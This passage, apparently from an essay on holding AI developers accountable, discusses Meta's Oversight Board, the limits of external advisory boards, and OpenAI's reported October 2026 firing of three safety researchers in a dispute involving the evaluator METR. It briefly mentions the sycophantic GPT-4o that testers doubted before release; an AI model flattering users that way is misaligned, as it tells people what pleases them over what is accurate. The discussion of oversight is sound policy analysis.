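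Meta has gone further with its social networks by creating an Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram and publishes its decisions. A separate trust funds the board, and Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on individual posts. Meta created the board to judge what people post, not what a chatbot writes. AI developers could adapt this arrangement, but a board that picks a few important cases would not change how most complaints about AI answers are handled.

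Outside advisers with less power have a poor record. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that boards of external observers proved unable to change AI companies from within. Their members raised concerns in public instead, which made company staff even less willing to work with them. The New York Times's public editors had similar trouble. Percy and d'Avila Garcez would monitor AI systems more after release, with users, customers and civil society reporting problems. That would give critics better evidence, but someone inside the company would still have to act on it.

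### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can notice faults before outsiders do, and some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release. Whether staff keep raising such doubts depends partly on what they think will happen to them if they do.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

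The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

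The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right, and they could both be partly true. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, such as details that would help somebody steal a model, but an evaluator like METR needs some sensitive information to do its work. A researcher might therefore break a confidentiality rule by giving METR something it ought to have, and OpenAI could then punish the breach without intending to punish the criticism.

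That distinction may not reassure other employees. They can see that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs after a dispute involving an outside evaluator, but they can't see the evidence from the investigation. Some may keep their doubts to themselves, and nobody can count the concerns that employees never raise. But if the researchers did mishandle information in a way that put people at risk, keeping them on because they were critics would also have been a mistake.

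OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty, and it was also the company the researchers had criticised. The Guardian avoided this conflict by letting only the Scott Trust dismiss its readers' editor. An AI developer could hardly give every safety researcher that protection, but it could agree in advance with an evaluator on what staff may share, and let someone outside its management judge any alleged breach before it dismisses anyone.
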